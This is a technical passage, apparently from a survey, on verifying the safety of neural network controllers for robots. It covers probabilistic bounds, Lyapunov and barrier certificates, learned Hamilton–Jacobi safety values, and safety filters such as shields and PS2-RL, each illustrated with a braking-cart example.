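When a verifier can't prove a property for every input, it can instead aim to prove it for most inputs. PT-LiRPA, which Marzari and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by combining linear bounds with sampling. Ordinary bound propagation computes a guaranteed range for every neuron, and the overestimates in these ranges add up from layer to layer. PT-LiRPA estimates the ranges by running the network on random inputs from the region being verified. The estimated ranges are narrower, so the final bounds are tighter and the verifier needs fewer splits.

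Some inputs may produce neuron values outside the estimated ranges. If 10,000 random inputs give a neuron values between 0.2 and 0.7, we can be 95 percent confident that at most about 0.05 percent of inputs from the same distribution would give a value outside that range. For a network with many neurons, the allowance for error has to cover all of them at once. This method limits the probability of an unsafe action at a given confidence level, but it no longer rules out a small region of inputs where the policy fails. Random samples may rarely fall in that region, yet the machine may enter it often in operation because the closed loop can steer it there repeatedly.

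PT-LiRPA also checks only one decision at a time, and even a small risk per decision adds up over a long run. To bound the risk over a whole run, engineers could use a verifier that accounts for how each action changes the next input, or they could test complete runs statistically.

### Larger networks and harder systems

Branch and bound on graphics processors can now verify single decisions by large networks. Closed-loop verification has mostly become faster. On a benchmark that pairs a simple car model with a 500-neuron controller, Akinwande and colleagues measured 16,348 seconds for a tool from 2022, 3,941 seconds for a more recent one and 79 seconds for CLIPPER. But the tools that returned to ARCH-COMP in 2026 could solve almost the same set of problems as in 2025.

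The quadrotor controller in the table, with about 9,300 parameters, is still far smaller than the networks that Kim and colleagues trained for their humanoid, which had 2.5 million.

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, avoided having to verify a planning network with millions of parameters. The large network only proposes a path, and a second network with at most 100 neurons steers the robot along it. They then verified the small network on one fixed path at a time. They applied this method to flights of a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, and stored the paths that passed in a library for use during operation. The guarantee does not cover new paths that the planner proposes later, unless those are verified too.

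For some tasks, the main obstacle to verification is something other than network size. The docking task has only four state variables and almost linear dynamics, yet no tool has solved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the task's speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of distance. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Only CORA produced a proof, and only after the range of every starting variable was cut to 40 percent of its original size, which left less than 3 percent of the original volume.

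Splitting the starting set helps, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes. Halving the range of each of a humanoid's 42 joint positions and velocities once would produce more than four trillion boxes.

All these proofs are about a model of the machine, so a proof that assumes dry-floor braking does not cover the cart on a wet floor. A verifier can treat the braking strength as unknown within a range, but this widens the set of possible states at every step. For contact between a foot and uneven ground, there may be no known range that is both reliable and narrow enough to be useful.

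Policies with memory are harder to verify because their actions depend on past observations. In a recurrent network, a list of numbers called the hidden state summarises the past. Simple ranges for these numbers include combinations that no real history could produce, so a verifier may report failures that can't happen. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proves that measuring exactly how many possible hidden states lead to a bad action is #P-hard, which is believed to be even harder than NP-hard. The paper's method trains a classifier to recognise realistic hidden states, then samples them to estimate the share that lead to a bad action. An estimate within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes about 18,000 samples by a standard formula. That estimate cannot rule out a failure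 in one history out of a thousand, and it depends on the classifier being right.

Camera input raises a different problem, because closed-loop verification needs a formula for the image the camera would record in each state. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a generative network to produce images for an aircraft taxiing on a runway, and verified the controller together with this network. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it may not cover an unusual shadow or a dirty lens.

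The longest ARCH-COMP task covers only 40 seconds. A closed-loop proof can extend to all future time if the set of possible states at some later step fits inside the starting set, because the same argument applies again. Over-approximation often makes the computed set too large to fit. The main alternative is to find a Lyapunov or barrier function, whose conditions a verifier can check over a single step.

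## Safety certificates learned alongside the policy

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state. If the change in that number over a single step meets a certain condition, the closed loop is stable or safe for all time.

In the linear quadratic regulator example, where step-by-step bounds kept growing, the state s actually becomes 0.382s at every step. Each step therefore multiplies the function V(s) = s² by 0.382², or about 0.146. Because this holds from any state, calculating the effect of one step is enough to show that V, and with it s, shrinks towards zero over time.

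### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and safety values

This V is a Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Such a function is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step under the policy. Learned functions rarely meet these conditions everywhere, so Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, prove them on a limited set S, which contains the states inside a chosen box where V is below some level ρ. From every state s in S, the next state s′ must lie in the box and satisfy

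V(s′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s),

for a fixed κ between 0 and 1. V(s′) is then also below ρ, so s′ belongs to S too. The same argument applies to the state after that, and so on forever. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1 percent of its starting value within 44 steps.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the argument can also allow for disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V in one step, the system still stays in S as long as ν is no more than κρ. It may no longer settle at the target, because the disturbances can keep it moving.

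A barrier function h is at least zero on a set of acceptable states and negative outside it. The policy may let h fall, but no faster than αh, where α is a positive constant. The permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. For the cart, h = x − v²/2 works. When the cart brakes at b m/s², h falls at a rate of v(1 − b). With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, h is 4 at 6 metres from the wall and may fall at 2 m/s, so the cart need not brake. At 3 metres, h is 1 and may fall at 0.5 m/s, so the cart must brake at 0.75 m/s² or more. At 2 metres, h is zero and the cart must brake fully. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a rule against any fall in h would be too restrictive. Under such a rule, the cart would have to brake fully however far it was from the wall.

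A control barrier function requires only that, in each state, at least one permitted action satisfies the barrier condition, so engineers can use it to override a policy's unsafe actions.

The Hamilton–Jacobi safety value is the smallest distance to failure over a whole run, under the policy that makes this distance as large as possible. A positive value means the system can stay safe, although some authors reverse the sign. While the cart approaches the wall, its safety value is x − v²/2, the distance left after full braking. At 2 m/s and 1.5 metres from the wall, the value is −0.5, because the cart needs another half metre to stop.

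For the cart, the exact safety value is a barrier function, and so is x − v², which satisfies the barrier condition with half-strength braking. This second function certifies fewer states, but all of them are safe. A certificate therefore only has to satisfy an inequality throughout its set, which is a more realistic requirement for a neural network than estimating the safety value accurately.

The policy also does not have to be close to optimal to be safe. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes early work by Perkins and colleagues, who designed several controllers with Lyapunov functions and used reinforcement learning only to decide when to switch between them. The safety guarantee held for every switching rule, so errors in the learned values could reduce the reward but not make the system unsafe.

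### What an approximate safety value proves

Suppose a network has learned the cart's safety value with a proven error of at most 0.1 metres. If the learned value of a state is above 0.1, the true value is above zero, so the cart can avoid the wall from there. A learned value of 0.05 does not prove that the state is safe, because the true value could be −0.05. At 2 m/s, the network is guaranteed to certify the cart only when it is more than 2.2 metres from the wall, although 2 metres is enough to avoid it. Without a proven bound on the error, even a large learned value does not guarantee that a state is safe.

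Testing the network on random states does not prove that its error is small everywhere, because the error can be large in the few states the tests miss, and a policy trained to maximize the learned value will tend to reach those states. Measuring the error also requires the true safety value, which nobody knows for most robots.

A policy based on the learned value can be unsafe even if the value's error is proven to be at most 0.1 metres. As with rewards, a policy that always picks the action with the highest learned value can lose up to twice the error, here 0.2 metres, at every step. The barrier condition avoids this problem because it applies to the actions the policy takes.

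### Computing safety values by reinforcement learning

Engineers can compute the safety value on a grid for small systems. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about six state variables. The calculation can also cover a fixed neural network controller. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, did this for a rover whose estimate of its state could be wrong by a limited amount. They bounded the actions the network could choose given such errors and assumed it would take the worst action within those bounds, so the result may be too cautious but never overstates safety.

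Reinforcement learning can estimate safety values for larger systems, because the value satisfies an equation much like Bellman's. Let l(s) be the current distance to failure. The smallest distance in a run is either the current one or the smallest one later on, so

V(s) = min{ l(s), max V(s′) },

where the maximum is over actions. This equation alone does not determine V. For a cart parked 3 metres from the wall, the next state is the same as the current one, so the equation becomes V = min{3, V}. The true value of 3 satisfies it, but so does −50.

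Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max V(s′) }.

For the parked cart, the only solution is now 3. In general, each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so standard learning methods work. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies such equations to humanoids, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value.

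For any γ below 1, however, the solution can be too high, because it gives some weight to the current distance, which is never smaller than the smallest distance still to come. The table shows the effect on the cart at 2 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds. The last column applies the earlier limit on accumulated error, ε/(1 − γ), to a network that adds at most 0.01 metres of error in each round of fitting.

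| γ | Excess in the discounted value | Distance at which it turns positive | Limit on accumulated fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.58 m | 1.42 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.99 | 0.14 m | 1.86 m | 1 m |
| 0.999 | 0.01 m | 1.99 m | 10 m |

With γ = 0.99, even the exact solution to the equation is positive at 1.9 metres, which is too close for the cart to stop. Raising γ corrects this but makes the guarantee about fitting errors much weaker.

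Other formulas keep the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the right place. In one that Ganai and colleagues attribute to Akametalu and colleagues, the cost is zero in acceptable states and positive in the others, and each step of delay multiplies a future violation by γ. The discounted violation never reaches zero, so the states with a value of zero are exactly the safe ones. But a network seldom outputs exactly zero. With γ = 0.99, a violation 500 steps ahead has less than 1 percent of its original size, so a small fitting error can hide it.

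*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards the first safe arrival in a base set. Later arrivals receive a smaller but still positive reward, so discounting does not change which states succeed. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also preserves the boundary between states that succeed and states that fail, and its numerical results agreed closely with Hamilton–Jacobi solutions. Both formulas remove the distortion from discounting, but the network's approximation error remains.

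Fisac and colleagues trained a simulated half-cheetah with 18 state variables, and later work covered in a survey by Ganai and colleagues reached 112 state variables, mostly lidar readings. Learned safety values have clearly helped train safer policies on systems far too large to solve on a grid. None of these results includes a proven bound on the worst-case error, so any safety guarantee has to come from another method.

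### A learner and a verifier

One way to get a guarantee is to have a learner generate a certificate and a verifier search for counterexamples. For the cart, suppose the learner starts with h = x − v²/4. The verifier finds a state that breaks the barrier condition at 2 m/s, 1 metre from the wall, where h is zero and falls at 1 m/s even under full braking. The learner adds this state to its training data and generates h = x − 0.6v². This h rises under full braking at any positive speed, so the verifier proves that no violating state exists and the loop stops. At 2 m/s, the cart now has to start braking 2.4 metres from the wall, although it could stop within 2.

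Computer scientists call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. For a neural network, the training loss penalises violations at the sampled states, and bound propagation with branch and bound can do the final check. The learner often adjusts the policy as well as the certificate, because a small change in behaviour may make a proof much easier. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive but reports that it works on many kinds of problem. The learner's errors can prevent the loop from finding a proof, but they cannot make the final proof wrong. A failed search does not show that the policy is unsafe, since another certificate might have worked.

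Calling a full verifier in every round is slow, so Yang and colleagues search for violations by gradient ascent during training and run the verifier only afterwards. Gradient ascent can miss violations, so finding none does not prove that none exist, but it is fast enough to supply large batches of useful counterexamples.

Yang and colleagues also require V to decrease only inside S. Earlier methods unnecessarily required it to decrease throughout the box, including in states from which the system might leave the box. On a planar quadrotor, the search could always find a violation of that earlier requirement, but training succeeded once the requirement was limited to S.

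### Systems with verified certificates

The table gives the time Yang and colleagues needed to verify their trained controllers. In the two tasks with limited sensors, the controller has to estimate its state, and the count of state variables includes the estimation errors.

| System | State variables | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
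| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h |

A formal proof can be wrong if the software that checks it has a bug. While testing an earlier verifier on a six-variable aircraft model, the team discovered that its code had skipped parts of the box. The corrected version could not verify the system.

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) worked on a version of the spacecraft docking task that no tool has solved in ARCH-COMP. They first trained controllers of different sizes with PPO and ran each 4,000 times. One with two hidden layers of 64 neurons obeyed the speed limit in every run, compared with 92 percent of runs for one with layers of 200 and 5 percent for one with layers of 32. Nearly all the controllers learned to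 dock, so success at the task was a poor indicator of safety.

For the proof, they trained a controller with two layers of 20 neurons together with a certificate V that covers both docking and safety. V is at most 1 in every starting state and above 1 in every unsafe state. Until the spacecraft docks, V must fall by at least 10⁻⁷ per step. V can therefore never reach an unsafe value, and because it cannot fall forever, the spacecraft must eventually dock. But if V never went below −10, the value they assign to the goal, the proof would guarantee docking only within 110 million steps, although most of the PPO controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

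Standard certificates of this kind could almost never be learned and verified within the 12-hour limit. Fixing V in advance for the goal and the unsafe states left less to learn and verify, and it worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction. To cover more distant starting positions, Mandal and colleagues trained a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate. Each controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous certificate covers. Five stages extended the guarantee to 11 metres, and the whole process took about 5.7 hours.

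The competition tools must verify the network they are given, but Mandal and colleagues could shrink and retrain theirs until a proof succeeded. Their method is therefore more useful for designing a controller than for approving a finished one.

Recent work has mainly made verification faster and more general. For continuous-time systems, the verifier must bound the certificate's gradient as well as its value. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks with smooth activation functions. On two benchmarks, its method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while an older solver took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the same networks. The paper's hardest case took 36 minutes and required more than three million regions.

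*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) extends verified control to disturbances that may grow with the state, and tests it on six systems. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network designs that automatically make V positive, leaving fewer conditions to check. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) gives the learner and verifier data instead of a formula for the dynamics. The first two papers list higher dimensions as an open problem. Marzari and colleagues write that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The verifier no longer has to follow long runs, but it still has to cover every state in the set. A humanoid has 42 state variables, compared with eight in Yang and colleagues' largest example.

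### Certificates for random dynamics

Random disturbances can make a fall in V at every step impossible to guarantee. A supermartingale certificate requires only that the function does not rise on average. Let B be a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and satisfies

E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s)

in every other state. An inequality due to the mathematician Jean Ville then implies that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s is at most B(s).

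Suppose a drone hovers 10 metres from a wall. Each second it moves 1 metre further away with probability 0.6, or a gust pushes it 1 metre closer with probability 0.4. Let B = (2/3)ⁿ, where n is the drone's distance from the wall in metres. Moving away multiplies B by 2/3 and moving closer multiplies it by 3/2, so the average factor is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1. B is 1 at the wall, so the drone's chance of ever hitting it is at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 percent. This bound covers all future time, whereas any number of trial runs would cover only a finite period.

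If B rises by at most c per step on average, the probability of failure within T steps is at most B(s) + cT. With c = 0.0001, a run of 500 steps adds 5 percentage points to this bound.

In 2022, Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger trained neural networks as supermartingales to prove that learned controllers stabilise random systems, using examples with two state variables. In 2023, Mathiesen and colleagues used bound propagation to verify a related kind of certificate, the stochastic barrier function. The verifier has to bound an average over the noise at every state, which is harder than bounding a single next state. It also needs the distribution of the noise, so if gusts push the drone back 50 percent of the time instead of 40, the 1.7 percent limit no longer holds.

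### Correcting a learned safe set with samples

When a system is too large for a verifier, engineers can use trial runs to correct the learned safety value. In 2024, Albert Lin and Somil Bansal did this with two statistical methods, scenario optimization and conformal prediction. Both start by drawing random states and running the learned policy from each. Suppose the cart hits the wall in some of 3,000 runs, and the highest learned value at the start of any of those crashes is 0.14 metres. The engineer then accepts only states with a learned value above 0.14 metres.

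Scenario optimization guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that a new random state has at most a 0.1 percent chance of passing the threshold and still leading to a collision. This is the 3/N rule again, and it holds even though the engineer chose the threshold from the same data, because the engineer adjusted only that one number. If a quarter of all states pass the threshold, up to 0.4 percent of those that pass may be unsafe.

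Conformal prediction gives a limit of 1/3,001, or about 0.03 percent, for the same threshold. This figure is an average over all the sets of 3,000 states the engineer might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that is much too low, and the engineer cannot tell from the average whether this has happened. The 95 percent confidence level in scenario optimization accounts for that risk.

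One badly misjudged state can make the threshold useless. If the learned value was 5 metres at the start of a run that ended in a collision, the engineer would have to reject almost every state. Both methods let the engineer ignore a few such cases, but doing so weakens the guarantee. Ignoring the nine worst failures raises the conformal limit to 10/3,001, or about 0.33 percent.

Like any test on random trials, both methods cover only runs of the tested length, with the same policy and dynamics, and with starting states drawn from the same distribution. If the policy always fails from a region that contains 0.05 percent of these states, there is a 22 percent chance that none of the 3,000 runs starts there. A cart that starts its daily routine in that region will hit the wall every day.

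## Safety filters that override the learned policy

A safety filter removes the need to show that a particular learned policy is safe, which is the aim of testing, verification and certificates. At each step the policy proposes an action, and a separate program uses a model of the machine to check that the machine could still stay safe after taking it. If the check fails, the filter executes another action that passes. The machine stays safe if it starts in a state from which safety is possible, the check is correct, and the model covers everything the machine really does. This holds even if the learner is untrained or arbitrarily wrong about values and gradients.

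Computer scientists often call such a filter a shield. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute one for a system with finitely many states. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states, then repeatedly marks any state where, whatever the policy does, the environment could push the system into a marked state. When there is nothing more to mark, the remaining states form a control-invariant set, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system inside it. The model of the system can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as a delivery drone's destination. Current methods handle models with billions of states, far fewer than the 10²⁴ cells in a grid for a quadrotor, so filters for continuous systems usually work differently.

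### Masking, replacement and projection

A barrier function can serve as the check. When the cart is x = 3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at v = 2 m/s, the barrier function h = x − v²/2 equals 1. With α = 1 per second, the barrier condition limits the fall in h to 1 m/s, so the cart must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more.

If the policy proposes only 0.2 m/s², the filter has to correct it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of doing this:

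- Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposal. A fail-safe controller might brake at the full 1 m/s², or the filter might draw a random command between 0.5 and 1.
- Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal, here 0.5. With several motors, this means solving a small optimisation problem at every step.
- Action masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions. With discrete actions, the filter deletes the unsafe options from the list. With continuous actions, it can rescale the policy's whole range, here from 0–1 to 0.5–1, so that an output of 0.2 becomes a command of 0.6.

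Krasowski and colleagues ran the first benchmark of action replacement, projection and masking on common control tasks, using an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained five model-free algorithms with ten runs each. The filtered controllers never left the safe set, even during training, while the unfiltered ones still had violations after they had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Projection also needed a fail-safe controller, because small numerical errors could leave its optimisation problem with no solution. Their version of continuous masking required the allowed actions to form a box aligned with the axes, which can exclude many safe actions. The pendulum has only two state variables and the quadrotor six, so the ranking may not hold for every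 robot.

### Simulating a backup policy

Finding a barrier function is often the hardest part, so many filters rely instead on a backup policy, a controller that can bring the machine to a known safe set, such as standing still. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup policy for a fixed period. If the simulated run breaks no constraint and ends in the safe set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it executes the backup policy.

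Safety follows by induction. The filter accepts an action only after confirming that the backup policy can take the machine from the next state to the safe set. If the next proposed action fails this check, the machine can follow the backup policy instead, so it always has a checked way to reach the safe set. Nobody has to prove anything about the backup policy in advance, because the filter tests it from each state a proposed action would lead to.

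Suppose the cart's backup policy is full braking and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. At 3 metres from the wall and 2 m/s, the learned policy's action is not to brake. After one step the cart would be 2.8 metres from the wall and could still stop with 0.8 metres to spare, so the filter allows it. If the learned policy never brakes, the filter takes over between 2 and 2.2 metres from the wall, whereas the barrier condition above would have required some braking from 4 metres onwards. A poor backup policy makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe. If the backup policy brakes at only half strength, the simulated cart needs twice the distance to stop, so the filter has to take over at about 4 metres.

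Simulating a single run is enough only if the model is deterministic. With disturbances, the filter has to bound all the runs that could follow, as in closed-loop verification. It starts from the machine's current state instead of a set of starting states, which keeps the bounds much tighter, but it has to finish before the next action is due.

### What filtering does to learning

A filter changes the data the learner receives. In the cart example, projection turns every proposal below 0.5 m/s² into 0.5. Proposals of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 therefore lead to the same next state and the same reward. If the best command is 0.7, a policy that proposes 0.2 can't learn from the result that it should brake harder. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

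The filter's effect depends on whether the engineer treats it as part of the environment or part of the policy. In the first case, the learning algorithm stays unchanged and the critic learns the value of each proposal, including the effect of the filter. A perfect critic would have zero gradient for proposals below 0.5, but a real critic's errors may happen to give the policy a nonzero gradient to follow.

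If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only the actions that the machine executes. Training then has to calculate how the executed action changes with the proposed one. When the proposal is below 0.5, the executed action doesn't change with it, so this derivative is zero, and multiplying the critic's gradient by it gives zero however accurate the critic is. With several motors, projection onto a smooth boundary removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary, but projection onto a corner can remove all of it.

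Markgraf and colleagues proved that the two designs have the same optimal values. For A2C, an algorithm with a random policy and a critic that estimates only state values, the two designs also produce identical updates. Random policies still have aliasing, although noise in their proposals reduces it slightly. If the cart's proposals average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about one in 740 exceeds 0.5 and lets the learner observe the effect of harder braking.

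The two designs differ for algorithms with deterministic policies. In tests with TD3, they performed about equally well on a pendulum. On a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, treating the filter as part of the policy gave clearly worse results, partly because several training runs never converged.

A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, proposing 0.2 when the filter requires 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.09, while proposing 0.3 lowers it by 0.04, so proposals closer to the safe actions again receive a higher reward. In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor benchmark, a penalty for triggering the filter raised the average reward above that of the unfiltered controllers. But the penalty also changes the objective, and in Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum task, a large weight made performance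 much worse.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the missing derivative. Markgraf and colleagues instead trained a second critic to predict future corrections from the actions the policy originally proposed. With this critic or a simpler penalty on each correction, placing the filter in the policy matched or beat placing it in the environment with a penalty on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

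Filtering can also make learning faster, because the policy spends no time on failures. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone might try to hit it. With a shield, the delivery drone learned the task in much less time and never crashed. They warn that shields can slow learning too, since a policy can sometimes learn something useful about the task from unsafe states.

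Training without a filter and adding one afterwards could avoid these complications. However, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the policy may come to rely on unsafe shortcuts. When the filter blocks them, the policy has not learned another way to do the task.

### When filtering costs no performance

Many researchers have assumed that a filter must limit how well a policy can eventually perform. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that it need not, provided the filter is perfect. Let Ω* be the largest control-invariant set of acceptable states. In every state in Ω*, a perfect filter

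1. always outputs an action after which every possible next state is also in Ω*, and
2. leaves the proposal unchanged if it already has this property.

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and stays fixed, that every training episode starts in Ω*, that the transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and that rewards are bounded. (It also needs Ω* to be closed and non-empty, and some technical conditions that make the expectations well defined.) It has three conclusions:

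- Whatever policies the learner tries during training, the system never leaves Ω*.
- An algorithm that converges on every discounted MDP with bounded rewards and fixed dynamics also converges when the filter is part of the environment.
- If a policy's value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, from every state in Ω*, then running it through the same filter gives a value within ε of the best safe policy's.

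The last conclusion follows from the filter's two properties. Any policy run through the filter is safe, so no filtered policy can have a higher value than the best safe policy. The filter also never alters a safe policy, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner and its value is unchanged. The two problems therefore have the same best value.

Safety depends only on the first property, whatever the learner does. The performance guarantee also requires the second property, which the barrier condition for the cart violates because it requires braking at 3 metres, when the cart could safely coast for a few more steps. The best policy under that filter may therefore be slower than the best safe policy. The guarantee also requires the policy to be nearly optimal from every state, which researchers can rarely show for deep reinforcement learning.

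Perfect filters are rare in practice. Grid methods can compute them, like safety values, only for systems with up to about six state variables, and the Safety Gymnasium tasks that Oh and colleagues wanted to test have more than 40 observed variables. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a backup policy and an approximate safety value for a simulated car. From these they built two filters. One accepted an action if the learned safety value was high enough. The other simulated the backup policy and accepted an action only if the car could still stop safely.

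SAC was trained with each filter on two tasks, with five runs per task. The filter based on the learned safety value allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. The filter that simulated the backup policy allowed none. Both filters used the same kind of learned components, but an error in the safety value can make an unsafe action look safe, whereas a bad backup policy fails visibly in the simulation. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. These results go beyond what the theorem guarantees, since neither filter was perfect, but the tasks were simple and the car's simulator modeled the car exactly.

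### PS2-RL

A June 2026 paper from MIT, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, presents PS2-RL, which combines a learned backup policy with projection. The method starts with a small base set around an equilibrium. This set is the only part that needs a proof, which shows that a simple linear controller keeps the system inside it forever. Reinforcement learning then trains the backup policy to reach the set quickly and safely from as many states as possible.

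At each step, the filter simulates the backup run from the current state and calculates how a small change in that state would alter the run. This turns the barrier condition into linear inequalities on the current action. They ensure that the safety margins along the backup run, and the margin for reaching the base set, don't shrink too fast. The filter then chooses the permitted action closest to the learned policy's action. The backup policy's action always satisfies the inequalities, so in theory a permitted action always exists. For the paper's quadrotor with a single height limit, there are 110 inequalities and four action variables, and the calculation takes about 0.6 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

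Because the projection is differentiable, the task policy can be trained with the filter as its last layer. The safety theorem holds for any task policy, trained or not, if the machine starts in a state from which the backup run succeeds. It assumes a known, deterministic model in which the actions enter linearly. It guarantees safety at the moments when the controller acts, and also between them if the dynamics are regular enough and the controller acts often enough.

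The tests used two simulated tasks whose target paths deliberately leave the safe region. In the first, a unicycle-like vehicle with three state variables had to follow a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre line. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a loop that peaks at 3.5 metres under a 3-metre ceiling. Each method had ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run. The table shows the share of safe episodes and the typical distance from the target path. Model predictive shielding is an earlier backup-policy filter.

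| Method | Vehicle, safe episodes | Vehicle, sideways error | Quadrotor, safe episodes | Quadrotor, position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a large penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC with a Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
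| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

SAC with a large penalty also had no violations in 10,000 episodes of the vehicle task, but that result supports only an upper bound of about 3 violations per 10,000 episodes. The theorem for PS2-RL rules out any violation in the modeled system.

The learned backup policy improved performance by letting the task policy operate in a larger region. It could recover from 84 percent of the relevant quadrotor states, compared with 60 percent for the hand-designed backup policy. Close to the ceiling, the figures were 69 percent for the learned policy and 36 percent for the hand-designed one.

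In another experiment, the researchers removed the filter from the quadrotor policy after training, and none of the episodes were safe. The policy had learned to rely on the filter for safety, so a software fault that disabled the filter would be dangerous. When they trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 percent larger.

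Ten state variables is a large number for reinforcement learning with a proof of safety, but unfiltered methods handle much larger systems. The G1 humanoid that FlashSAC trained to climb stairs has 29 joints, which gives 58 joint positions and velocities, not counting the motion of the body. The PS2-RL filter's computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables, so going from 10 to 58 would multiply it by about 200. That growth is far slower than the exponential growth of a grid, and faster computers might handle it. The assumptions about the model are a bigger obstacle. They require dynamics that change at a limited rate with the state, which a foot striking the floor violates, and they leave out disturbances. The researchers have not yet tested PS2-RL on hardware.

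### Overcautious filters and states with no safe action

A filter may reject safe actions because its safe set is too small, its backup policy is weak, or its model uses worst-case assumptions about the environment. Krasowski and colleagues note that an overly conservative filter might keep a car stopped at the side of the road forever. They also found that projection can make this worse over time. Projection often moves the system to the edge of the safe set, where fewer actions are safe at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the policy with almost no actions to choose from.

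Allowing a small risk can improve performance. In another experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone had to deliver a package between buildings in gusty wind. A shield that allowed no risk forced it to fly all the way around a building. With shields that limited the risk to 3 or 5 percent over the next 20 steps, the drone took a shorter route. It also learned faster and collected more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

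But a risk limit of this kind does not bound the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action and a shortcut that fails 10 percent of the time. The shield permits an action if some choice of later actions keeps the chance of failure over the next four steps at or below 10 percent. It permits the shortcut because the policy could take the safe action afterwards, and it permits the shortcut again at the next step for the same reason. A policy that takes the shortcut four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A shield that tracked the risks already taken could prevent this, but it would be harder to compute and more conservative.

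In some states no action is safe. If the cart is 1.5 metres from the wall and approaching it at 2 m/s, no filter can prevent a collision. Two requirements can also conflict. Suppose a second cart is following closely and will hit the first if the first brakes harder than 0.4 m/s². If avoiding the wall requires braking at 0.5 m/s² or more, no command satisfies both requirements, even though each would be easy to meet alone.

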